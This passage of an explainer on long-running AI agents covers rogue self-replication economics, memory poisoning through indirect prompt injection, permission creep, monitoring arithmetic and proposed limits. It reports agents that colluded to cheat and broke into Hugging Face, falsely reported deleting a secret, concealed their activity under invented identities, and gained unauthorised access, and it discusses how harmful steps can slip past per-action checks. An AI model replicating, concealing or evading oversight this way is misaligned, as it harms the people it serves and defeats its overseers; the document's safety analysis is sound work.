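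An agent that pays for each call to a model needs far less. Qu and colleagues cite MiniMax, a Chinese developer, which puts the cost of running an agent on its M2.5 model at about $1 an hour.

| How the agent runs | Cost per hour | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| On eight rented accelerators, all the time | $24 | $17,520 |
| On bought model access, all the time | $1 | $730 |
| On bought model access, five minutes a day | $1 | $2.50 |

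The last two rows leave out the low cost of a small server to store the notes and run the timer. An agent on the chair-frame schedule could therefore run for years on a forgotten prepaid balance without earning anything.

An agent that works all day has to find customers. Qu and colleagues cite one person's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. At that rate, it would earn about $870 a month, which would just cover round-the-clock model access but only 5% of the rent on the accelerators. The report also covers only a single week, and websites may not keep paying for thousands of automated posts.

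Agents can make self-hosting cheaper by sharing a machine. If twenty agents used one loaded model, each would have to earn only $876 a month, though all twenty would stop if the machine did. An agent that spread to other people's devices would avoid rent, and the owners would pay for the electricity. But those devices can run only small models, and the owners can unplug them.

An agent can buy access to a model cheaply, but the model provider then handles every request and can close the account. Self-hosting removes that dependence but costs 24 times as much, and the agent still has to rent accelerators from somebody.

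### When would the number of copies grow?

One surviving agent is a much smaller problem than a growing population. Qu and colleagues give the condition for a line of copies to last:

rate of new copies > rate of removal.

Removal has to include every way a copy can stop running, whether a cloud company shuts it down, it runs out of money, or it fails after a software update.

Income limits how fast copies can appear. Suppose each self-hosted copy earns $20,000 a month. After paying rent it has $2,480 left, so it needs about seven months to save the first month's rent for another copy. Every 100 copies would start about 14 new ones a month. If ten disappeared each month, the population would grow by 4% a month and reach about 160 after a year. If 20 disappeared, it would fall to about 48. People could therefore shrink the population without finding every copy, as long as they removed more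 than about 14% each month.

A small population can also die out by chance, even when the condition holds. If each copy's fate is independent, the chance that a population starting from one copy eventually dies out is the removal rate divided by the rate of new copies. With the figures above, that is 10 ÷ 14, or 71%. For a population starting from ten copies, the chance is 0.71^10, or about 3%. Removing copies early is therefore much more effective than putting in the same effort later.

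Real copies wouldn't fail independently, though. If all of them used the same model provider, one decision by that company could shut down every one in an afternoon. The devices in Anthropic's scenario have many owners, so no single decision would remove all the copies. If those copies doubled every four days, the owners would have to remove about 16% of them every day to keep the number steady.

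### The rogue-replication threat model

In 2024, METR set out a threat model called rogue replication, in which AI agents copy themselves, get their own resources and operate beyond human control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, argues that other dangerous capabilities amplify existing risks, whereas a replicating system could escape human oversight. It predicts that natural selection would follow, with copies that earn more or are harder to remove replacing the others.

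*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same danger for an organisation that uses agents. A population of agents could outlive its original task and keep running without authorisation. Instances the organisation believed it had shut down might still be spending money and taking actions that others could trace back to the organisation.

Model providers, cloud companies and payment services can each cut an agent off by closing its account, and an agent needs several of these services at once. Qu and colleagues reply that an agent can spread its work over several providers and countries, so central control affects "prevalence, not existence". That is probably true, but prevalence matters a great deal. Frequent closures could remove agents faster than new copies appear, leaving only a few that barely cover their costs.

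Providers would have to notice an agent before they could cut it off. Many businesses rent accelerators, and an agent that paid its bills and did ordinary work would look much like any other customer. Cutting off access is therefore more effective once an agent has already caused trouble.

Another objection is that stolen weights become outdated quickly. If the length of task that leading models can complete keeps growing tenfold a year, the best models a year from now will complete tasks ten times as long as a model stolen today can. Customers would then have little reason to pay for the stolen model's work. Suppose a stolen copy earns $30,000 a month at first, and competition cuts the price of its work by 10% a month. After six months, it would earn about $16,000 a month, less than its rent.

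The agent might avoid becoming outdated by switching models. It could download a newer open-weight model or buy access to one, and its notes would be easy to move. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) describes tests by the AI lab Irregular in which agents switched their underlying model without being told to. Switching would maintain the agent's ability to earn money, but any goal that came from the old model's training would remain in the old weights. Ageing is therefore a bigger obstacle for a stolen model with its own aims than for a project that any good model could continue.

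The third objection is that a willing human host may matter more than anything the AI can do by itself. A person has a bank account, an address and identity documents, so a host could get an agent past the check that every model failed in RepliBench. The host could also replace a broken computer or pay a bill the agent couldn't afford. On this view, self-replication tests focus on the wrong thing, because an agent with a loyal host could last for years with very modest abilities.

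People might do this for several reasons. Bengio and colleagues suggest that some might want to remove restrictions on AI systems because they have become attached to the systems or think less human control would be good, though it is unclear how many people feel this way. Qu and colleagues expect others to release agents for profit or as experiments, much as Bitcoin began. They describe arrangements in which copies share a wallet with the developer or pay the developer part of their earnings. They think these arrangements are likely to appear before fully independent agents because developers make money from them.

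The AI's abilities still matter, since a person hosting it can support only so many copies. Somebody might pay $730 a month for one agent, but a thousand would cost $730,000 a month, so the agents would probably need to earn money to cover it. Having a host also makes an agent easier to stop in some ways. A developer who shares a wallet with the copies can withdraw the money, and a court can order a known host to turn off the machine.

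## How could persistence lead to serious harm?

An agent can do serious harm without breaking free of its operator, because the operator may have stopped paying attention. Some routes from persistence to harm begin with carelessness or an honest mistake, others begin with a fraudster, and only one requires an AI system with an aim of its own. Researchers have observed agents starting programs that never stop, but there is no public case of an agent pursuing a hidden aim for months.

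### Agents that outlive their purpose

In a 2024 article in *The Atlantic*, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain warned about agents that people set going and then forget. He compared them to abandoned satellites, which stay in orbit long after they stop being useful. Such an agent needn't be sophisticated. Zittrain treats agency as a matter of degree, and in the Berkman Klein Center's *controlling ai agents* (2024) he describes it as a set of dials that people can turn up from 0 to 11.

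Suppose a housing association tells an agent to warn any tenant whose rent is two weeks late, and to start eviction proceedings after three warnings. A year later, the association lets some tenants pay on the 20th of the month instead of the 1st. The employee who set up the agent has left, and nobody updates its instructions. Still following the original instructions, the agent sends these tenants a warning every month, and after three months it starts filing to evict them.

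An agent can also set up a lasting task that its user never intended. The tianpan.co blog post *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* (2026) describes how a chat request can become a scheduled job. The user may not remember asking for it and has no list of jobs to check. Security specialists use the term "zombie agents" for agents that still have valid credentials after their owner or purpose is gone.

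*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes an experiment from February 2026. Twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that ran around the clock on OpenClaw, with their own memory, email accounts and machines. Within days, one researcher asked an agent to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch whether the file went out of date. The agent started two programs with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, the agent correctly answered that the programs would waste resources and be hard to stop later, but it left both running.

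The experiment also produced evidence against the worry. The agents rarely scheduled work for themselves unless their owners told them to, and they kept asking for detailed instructions, in one case even though the owner had told the agent to act autonomously. But these agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and companies now sell always-on agents meant to take more initiative.

For decades, organisations have forgotten to turn off scheduled jobs, which usually wastes only a little money. An agent is somewhat different because it can interpret inputs its designer didn't anticipate. An old script that receives an unexpected message normally stops with an error, whereas an agent will probably find some way to respond. The harm depends mainly on what the agent still has permission to do.

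### Errors that build on each other

Suppose an agent orders supplies for a hospital pharmacy. Each month it takes the previous order as its estimate of what the hospital needs and adds 2% to be safe. After three years it is ordering about twice as much as necessary (1.02^36 ≈ 2.04), but no order looks odd next to the one before. If each month's error were equally likely to be 2% too high or 2% too low, the errors would partly cancel, and after three years the order would typically be off by about 12%.

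The pharmacy's error grows because the agent uses its own output as evidence. In practice, somebody would run out of shelf space and ask why, since physical goods give people many chances to notice such a mistake. A false credit rating or research finding takes up no space, so it can spread much further before anybody checks it.

An agent's reports on its own work can also be wrong. In one case that Shapira and colleagues describe, a researcher persuaded an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting messages, so it wiped its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and the agent's owner had to reinstall the email software. If an agent saves a report like that to its notes, it starts every later session with a false belief about what it has done.

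Errors that have spread into memory may survive an attempt to undo them. Tallam tested this by changing an agent's self-description from careful to decisive, letting it build up memories, and then restoring the original description. Another model scored how decisive the agent's answers were on five problems, such as how to handle a suspicious payment. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the shift remained.

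This was a very small experiment on GPT-4.1-mini, an old and fairly weak model. The memories also recorded users rewarding speed and confidence, so the agent may have been following preferences it had good reason to remember. Still, an operator who restores the one easily readable file could wrongly conclude that the agent is back to normal.

Better models reduce the risk of small errors compounding, but don't remove it. GPT-6 Astra ran a vending machine for a simulated year with no visible decline, so small errors don't always compound. But the simulation gave it a bank balance and a stock list to check itself against. Compounding is more dangerous when the agent has only its own records to check.

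### False information planted in memory

Agents read emails, web pages and documents that strangers have written. An attacker can hide instructions in this material, and the model may follow them as if they came from its operator. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In an ordinary chat, the effect usually ends with the session. But if the agent saves the attacker's claim to its memory, it can retrieve the claim weeks later, when nobody is looking at the original message.

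*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, classifies the attacks partly by how long they last. A hostile prompt lasts for one session, while false material in an agent's memory can persist and redirect the agent's goal or act as a backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to influence the agent later. Some planted instructions also make the agent write them out again in later sessions, so deleting one copy may not be enough to remove them.

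In the chair-frame example, a fraudster might email the agent to say that the supplier has changed banks. If the agent had to pay the supplier that day, a manager might connect the payment with the strange email. But suppose the agent saves the new account details in its notes on day 2 and pays the £8,000 invoice on day 16. The payment then looks routine in the log because it went to the account on file, and the agent has no reason to recheck where the account number came from.

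The survey cites research in which a few planted documents were enough to steer the answers of a system that looks up documents before it responds. This resembles memory poisoning, except that the attacker plants the material in a shared library rather than in the agent's own notes. An attacker may also be able to ask the agent directly instead of hiding text. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners. One researcher got an agent to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, by complaining about a lost message and claiming to be short of time. The researchers didn't follow OpenClaw's advice to keep untrusted people away from an agent's chat channels, so a more careful owner would have been safer.

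An attacker who poisons an agent's memory with a false note cannot depend on it working. The attacker has to guess how the agent will use the note a month later, and the note may be left out of a summary or rank below a more relevant one in a search. Because the note is written text, an investigator who suspects it can also find and delete it. People are vulnerable to the same fraud, but an investigator can't search their memories for when they acquired a false belief. The attack is most effective when the false claim gets into a file that the scaffold loads every session, which is also where a careful operator keeps the most important instructions.

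### Access that accumulates

Managers tend to approve permissions one at a time, but the danger often comes from the combination. Suppose an agent gets permission in March to read invoices, in July to edit supplier records and in November to approve payments under £1,000. Three managers have each approved a sensible request. Accountants normally keep these powers apart, because anyone who has all three can invent a supplier and pay it.

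The number of combinations grows faster than the number of permissions. Five permissions make 10 pairs and 20 make 190, before counting groups of three or more. A manager reviewing the twentieth request would have to compare it with all 19 earlier permissions to catch a bad pair.

An agent can accumulate access without seeking it, because nobody withdraws old permissions. An agent that plans far enough ahead might also have a reason to ask for slightly more access than each job needs, since the extra access could be useful later. The evidence for neglect is much better than the evidence for deliberate accumulation. Dehghantanha lists overly broad credentials as a common condition for attacks on agents, because an attacker who takes over one agent can use them to move into other systems. An agent that has worked for a company for five years may therefore be a more attractive target than a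 new one, even if it has never done anything wrong.

An agent's money and computing power can build up in much the same way, through budget increases that each seem justified by the last quarter's results. If the agent could also set up working copies of itself, these resources would determine how many it could run.

An agent that slowly accumulates permissions leaves a record that people can check. It may take millions of actions in a year, but it probably holds a few dozen permissions, which an employee could review in an afternoon. However, the bank, the email provider and the stock system each keep a separate list, so no one can see everything the agent is able to do until somebody combines the lists.

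### One aim across many sessions

An AI system could also have an aim that neither its developer nor its operator intended. If the aim came from training, every instance of the model would have it, and a new instance could continue pursuing it where the last one stopped. The instances wouldn't have to contact each other directly. Shkolnikov points out that agents can influence one another through shared files, as when one changes a document and another responds. One session might leave a useful note, a second might ask for a permission, and a third might use that permission, even though no session contained the whole plan.

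In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing shared messages about how to cheat and went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that staff failed to notice the messages for weeks. The incident is strong evidence that separate agents can work together in ways their developer didn't intend, but much weaker evidence of a long-range aim. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the agents acted as they did because they were trying to complete the tests it had set them. The company also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for using unintended methods, which may have made them more likely to do so.

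In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), the technology writer Glyn Moody argues that calling such agents "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but obscures important issues. The word implies that the agents turned against the people they worked for, when they were trying too hard to complete their assigned tasks. It also makes it easy to overlook the people who designed the tests. Anthropic partly blames its own operational security for similar incidents with Claude models.

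Some researchers use the word "rogue" without implying a motive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a pilot assessment of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, calls the danger it examines "rogue deployment". Hugging Face suffered the same break-in whatever the agents were trying to do. But motive matters a good deal for persistence, because an agent that breaks rules to pass a test has no obvious reason to continue once the test is over, while an agent with an aim of its own would have one.

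Concealment is a more worrying sign, because a long-range plan would need it. Moody quotes a report from the UK AI Security Institute on a test in which an agent invented several human identities to persuade a real volunteer to accept malicious code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It did this while still pursuing a task from the test.

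Developers replace their models every few months, so a hidden aim would have to do more than resist drift. If the aim exists only in one model's weights, the model has to achieve it before being replaced, or the aim has to carry over to the successor.

### Why people stop watching

These routes become more dangerous when an agent runs for longer than anyone pays attention to it. Staff turnover causes much of the problem. If one in five employees leaves each year, there is about a one in three chance that the person who set up an agent is still there after five years. Successors may inherit a working system with no explanation of what it is for, and they may reasonably be afraid to turn it off.

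Agents also produce far more text than people can read. In August 2026, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had in January gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. Spending one minute on each of those would take a person about 85 years of full-time work.

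The larger search found the January incident and three others that Anthropic already knew about, but nothing else as serious. This is encouraging because it means AI can search records on a scale that no human team could. It is less reassuring that a Claude model was checking other Claude models, because it may share their blind spots. The search also came seven months after the first incident.

Even when people see a warning, they may not recognise what it means. Sabin reports that a team at OpenAI had observed an agent using the message board in late May, before the attack on Hugging Face in July. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. Each warning looked minor by itself. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of the early signs could have led to a faster response.

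Steps that are each harmless can be dangerous together, and a long gap between them makes the connection harder to see. Suppose an agent helps run a town's water supply. In January it makes a pressure alarm less sensitive, because most of its alerts have been false. In April it cuts pipe inspections from every four weeks to every eight to save money. In September it takes a backup pump out of service for repair. An engineer approves each change for a good reason. When a pipe bursts in October, the alarm stays silent, nobody has inspected the pipe for seven weeks, and the backup pump is still out of service.

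### More time also means more chances to catch it

A long-running agent gives its supervisors more opportunities as well. Suppose they check a random share c of its actions and recognise a bad action with probability r when they check one. The chance that they catch at least one of n bad actions is

1 − (1 − c × r)^n.

If supervisors check 1% of actions and recognise every bad action they check, they have a 5% chance of catching an agent that takes 5 bad actions, but a 63% chance if it takes 100. The last column of the table shows the chances if they recognise only one in ten of the bad actions they check.

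| Bad actions | Caught if checkers recognise every bad action | Caught if they recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

A harmful plan that takes many steps is at serious risk of detection, even if the steps are spread over a year or a thousand instances of the AI, because supervisors need to recognise only one step as harmful. They can then search the whole log for similar actions, and a persistent agent's notes may help them reconstruct what it was doing. A plan that needs hundreds of recognisably bad actions is likely to fail even under fairly light supervision.

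But if no single step looks bad, r is zero, and the chance of catching the agent stays at zero no matter how long it runs. The three changes at the water company would pass any check of individual actions. Supervisors would have to examine sequences of actions instead, which takes more time and requires them to know what a dangerous sequence looks like.

The formula also assumes that the checks are random. If a company reviews only payments above £500, it will never review an agent's bad payments of £400. The agent might not be evading review on purpose, since its mistakes might just happen to involve small sums.

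Detection may also come too late. If supervisors check a random 1% of actions and recognise every bad one they check, an agent takes 100 bad actions on average, counting the one they catch. If each overcharges a customer by £50, the company can refund the £5,000. If the first bad action permanently deletes a hospital's records, catching the agent afterwards does little for the patients. The hardest agents to stop in time are those that behave well for a year, keep their permissions and then do something irreversible in a minute, because random checks during that year would find nothing wrong.

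### Losing influence without a plot

People could lose control of important decisions even if every agent did its job and had no hidden aim. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, companies need customers with wages to spend, and states need taxpayers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

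If AI systems do most of the work, most income will no longer go to workers, and people will have less influence as customers. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. These changes can reinforce each other, because companies that gain economic power can use it to shape laws and public opinion in their favour. Firms that keep people closely involved in every decision may lose business to those that don't, so even managers who dislike the trend have a reason to go along with it.

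Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may keep getting richer from shares or state payments while AI systems make a growing proportion of decisions, and rising incomes could hide this loss of influence. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is growing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

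Persistent agents would contribute to serious harm by filling a role for so long that nobody else can do it. Suppose a town council uses an agent to assess building applications for ten years. The planners retire, and young people don't train for a job they expect AI to do. The council can still legally switch the agent off, but building work would stop if it did. Switching it off becomes more disruptive each year the agent runs.

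*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives, and there is little direct evidence that the process it describes has begun. Labour's share of income in the United States stayed close to 60% for over a century, through several waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines replaced particular tasks and left people to move into more complex work, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly everything. Whether they are right depends on how broad AI's abilities become.

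*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their power. The criticism has some force, because millions of people who lose their incomes would still have votes for some time and could demand taxes, bans or public ownership. Strikes and political turmoil could also slow the building of data centres. Kulveit and colleagues expect economic power to weaken that resistance, and they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The outcome depends heavily on whether people act while they still have economic bargaining power.

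### How likely is a catastrophe?

The most detailed public assessments concern AI agents that work inside the companies that develop them. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues) judged the risk of misaligned actions by Anthropic's models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's August 2026 assessment, which covered models up to mid-July, rated the risk as low.

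METR's reviewers agreed with the August rating as their best guess, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

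Limited capability is a good reason to consider today's risk low, but it becomes a weaker reason with each new model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Later that month, Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure, so evaluators may be slow to notice when limited capability no longer keeps the risk low. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that capabilities can change suddenly as models grow.

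As models become more capable, arguments that the risk is low will have to rely more on safeguards and on evidence about what the models are inclined to do. Jurkovic and colleagues doubt that the present evidence is good enough. It could improve, since stronger models also make better monitors. Capability is also uneven. Agents that can finish a week of programming still lose money when they run real businesses, and a year-long secret project would need judgement as well as programming skill. The risk probably rises more slowly than the time horizon, but nobody has measured by how much.

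Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that growing capabilities don't by themselves make a catastrophe likely. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because factories had to reorganise before they could use it well. They expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. Even a very capable agent can't operate a power station without access to its controls, and a company has commercial reasons not to give control to an agent it can't rely on.

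Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can cause serious harm through accidents, inequality and the concentration of power. They are sceptical of numerical estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, because there are no comparable past events to base them on. The same criticism applies to confident predictions of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary precautions and the ability to recover from failures are worth having whatever the probability is.

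The events of 2026 partly support both sides. Sabin reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of Astra, and Alabama's attorney general began an investigation. Institutions would respond in the same way to an accident with a normal technology. But the newest models start work inside AI companies long before the rest of the economy has adapted to them, so slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection there. Companies also don't always hand over authority slowly. OpenAI, for example, quickly decided to turn dots on by default for large business customers.

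## Which limits on persistence have been proposed, and would they work?

The forgotten eviction agent did harm because it kept running, kept following old instructions and could still file papers with a court. Changing any one of these would have prevented the harm. Some proposed limits would restrict how long an agent runs, restrict what it remembers or take back its permissions. More drastic ones would stop developers from building certain agents. Limits on permissions look the most useful because they work regardless of an agent's model or goals. Current law contains almost none of these limits.

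### End dates and budgets

An end date makes an agent stop unless somebody renews it, so it doesn't keep running just because nobody has stopped it. If the eviction agent had needed renewal every six months, it would have stopped within six months of the departure of the employee who set it up, unless a colleague had taken it over.

An end date limits an agent's persistence but not its portability, since people can still copy its weights and notes. It also doesn't change a goal the agent learned in training. End dates stop useful agents too. If nobody renews a dentist's reminder service, for example, patients may miss their appointments.

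Reviewers can easily start renewing agents out of habit. A company with 200 agents that each need renewal every 90 days would have about 811 renewals a year, or more than three every working day. At 20 minutes each, they would take about 270 hours. If a reviewer has a 50% chance at each review of noticing that an agent no longer has a purpose, the agent has a 6% chance of getting through four reviews. If the reviewer approves renewals with little checking and has only a 5% chance of noticing, the agent has an 81% chance. Zhu and Cai warn that approval requests may be too frequent, too technical or too late to affect the decision that matters. A company would probably do better to review the agents with the most access every few months and the rest once a year.

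An agent's end date also has to apply to its job. Otherwise, somebody can copy the agent's notes into a new agent with a new end date and continue the job.

Spending caps limit the damage an agent can do before anyone checks its work. The agent with the chair frames could pay up to £8,000 at a time, so its cap would not have stopped it paying the same invoice twice. A second cap of £24,000 for the whole contract would have blocked the final payment on day 42, and somebody would have found the duplicate then. Caps on computing spend are much weaker. An agent that runs for five minutes a day costs about $2.50 a month, so a budget of $100 would last more than three years.

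### Resets and records of where notes came from

An operator can also restrict what an agent carries from one session to the next. One way is data minimisation, which means storing no more than the job needs. It is among the measures listed in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A periodic reset goes further and deletes all the agent's notes. This removes any false claims planted by a fraudster and any goals the agent wrote down for itself, but not goals in the model's weights.

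A reset also deletes information that makes the agent useful. Resetting the chair-frame agent on day 10, for example, would have deleted its note that the first delivery had moved to day 16.

Resets can make an agent more dangerous if they delete its safety instructions along with its other notes. Suppose an agent has saved its rule about changes to suppliers' bank details as an ordinary note. A reset deletes the note, and the agent later pays a fraudster. Keeping such rules in a fixed file that resets don't erase avoids this, but anything harmful in that file will also survive.

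A less destructive option is to rewind an agent to an earlier point. *L3M* (2026), a design for agents that extend their own software, lets an operator choose which turn to return to. The system restores files that the agent changed and keeps the full log. It can't undo a web request that has already left the machine, so rewinding won't reverse a payment or recall an email.

Operators could also keep the memory and record where each entry came from. Shkolnikov says a persistent agent needs a boundary that covers these records, along with its authority and stored state. In the bank-details fraud, the note with the new account number would be labelled "email from an unknown sender, day 2", and the scaffold could block payments that use information with that label.

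Summaries make this harder. If 5% of an agent's notes come from strangers and each summary combines 20 notes, about 64% of the summaries will contain something from a stranger. If the scaffold labels all of those untrusted, the agent could soon do very little, but treating them as trusted would let the fraudster's account number through. It is safer to leave the few facts that matter most, such as account numbers, out of summaries.

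### Permissions that run out

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would give every permission a built-in lifetime that delegation cannot extend. If a main agent's permission to spend money ends on 30 June and it delegates part of the job to a subagent, the subagent's permission also ends on 30 June, even if the main agent requests a later date. The system would remove expired permissions and reject open-ended delegation. An agent whose permissions have expired could keep its notes, model and goals, but it could no longer move money or change files.

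Permissions can be limited in scope as well as duration. The workshop could have given its agent a credential that allowed payments only to the supplier's known account and expired a week after the last delivery was due. The agent could not then have paid the fraudster's account, even if the account number had got into its notes.

The order of the steps in retiring an agent also matters. When an operator retires an agent under *L3M*, the system removes its authority at once but deletes its memory later, which gives investigators time to read it. The system also retires any subagents, starting with those furthest down the chain, so none is left running without the agent that started it. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for economies in which agents trade with each other, would retire agents that have finished their missions and preserve their contract history, but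 it leaves the procedure to future work.

Short-lived permissions interrupt legitimate work. If the last chairs arrive ten days late, the agent can't pay for them until a manager extends its credential. Managers who get tired of this may start granting a year at a time, which brings back the original problem.

Permissions that expire also fail if the agent has another way to get access. An agent that knows its user's ordinary password can log in as the user, and the bank will see nothing unusual. It might also pay a person to do what it can't. Zhu and Cai discuss a February 2026 study of 303 jobs posted on RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents can hire people. About a third of the jobs came through channels meant for software, and jobs on the site included impersonating people and getting around identity checks. The study covered one website at one moment, so it doesn't show how common the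 practice is.

### Whose agent is it?

Withdrawing a permission requires knowing which agent holds it and who is responsible for that agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposed agent identifiers for this purpose. An identifier could link to a record of who made the agent, who runs it and what it is for. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests tying agents to their users through existing login systems such as OpenID, which lets people sign in to many websites with one account.

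Standards bodies have started work on some parts of these proposals. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency*, developers of the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools, are developing an authorisation framework that builds on OAuth, a common system for giving one program limited access to another. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is receiving proposals for identifying agents and for proving that one agent has delegated work to another.

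Identifiers make it easier to find the person who can switch an agent off, but they don't remove portability, persistence or long-range goals. Toner and colleagues point out that identifiers may reduce privacy, and that it isn't obvious what counts as a unique agent. If the chair-frame agent switches to a different model in week three, the workshop would still want it to keep the same identifier, because its permissions and unfinished job are the same. But two copies of one model working for rival companies need different identifiers.

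An identifier for an AI agent is little help if it doesn't lead to anyone responsible for the agent. Cowen and Pearson (2026), in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, call an agent untethered if there is no practical way to trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. This can happen by accident. For example, Broughel notes in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents* that an agent's creator may die or disappear, or its owner may turn out to be a shell company. Requiring a second named person would help if the creator died, but not if the owner were a shell company.

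Cowen and Pearson explore whether capital requirements could govern untethered agents, which nobody controls. The capital might provide money for people the agents harm. But because nobody could make such an agent comply, the requirement would depend on banks and customers refusing to deal with agents that couldn't prove they had the money.

### Should developers build such agents at all?

The limits above leave developers free to build any agent they like. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) instead proposes that governments forbid developers to build "sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to make them. The paper argues that an agent planning far ahead has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that testing is unlikely to reveal this.

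*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, describes a dilemma in testing. To find out whether an agent would try to get around human control, evaluators have to give it an opportunity. A real opportunity is dangerous, but a capable agent may recognise a fake one. This worry looks stronger now than in 2024, since Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending-machine test.

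A ban on long-term planners is the proposal aimed most directly at long-range goals, but it is also the hardest to put into a rule, because nobody has a good way to measure how far ahead a model's goals extend. METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, so we can't use it to decide which agents the ban would cover. A company might also get around the ban by linking short-range services with a scheduler, since no single service would be a long-term planner.

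Regulators could set a threshold for AI systems based on the computing power used to train them, as a rough measure of their abilities. But *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) argues that such a threshold misses agents that gain abilities while running, for example from new tools. It proposes regulating agents by how far they operate autonomously instead.

The ban could also mean giving up large benefits. The planning ability that makes an agent dangerous is much the same ability it would need to run a clinical trial or rebuild a damaged bridge. A country that adopted the ban would lose relatively little if Drexler's bounded services could do such work nearly as well. Otherwise, it would give up a great deal and have a strong incentive to drop the ban when another country didn't join.

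In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) would instead rule out systems that can write and run new code beyond predefined constraints, because such systems could override human control. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control. They describe five levels of agent. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, people decide which functions exist, and the model decides which to use and when. At the highest, the model writes and runs new code.

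Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on a review of research, products and the values that people attach to them, which includes no measured rates of harm. The review makes a good case that risks grow as users give up control. But it also finds that some benefits grow with autonomy, such as assistance for people who need it, and it can't show that the risks outweigh the benefits at the highest level of autonomy. People may also approve a semi-autonomous agent's actions by reflex, which would leave them with little real control.

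A ban on full autonomy would not prevent persistence, because a service with a fixed set of functions can run for ten years. Full autonomy can also be dangerous without persistence, since an agent that writes its own code can do serious damage in a minute. It is unclear which current products the ban would cover. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, and Meta's Muse builds its own tools, but both normally work inside isolated environments that engineers have set up. Whether they stay within "predefined constraints" depends on how well those environments contain them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests certifying an agent's level of autonomy, defined by the role its user keeps. A regulator could then accept an agent for one job and refuse it for another.

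### What the law requires

None of the main laws on advanced AI in California, New York and the European Union limits how long an agent can run, requires an end date, or assigns responsibility for switching off an agent whose operator has gone. The table shows the closest provisions.

| Text | Who has the duties | Closest provision to a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Large developers must review their safety framework every year |
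| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of models above the same threshold | Large developers must renew a disclosure statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes |
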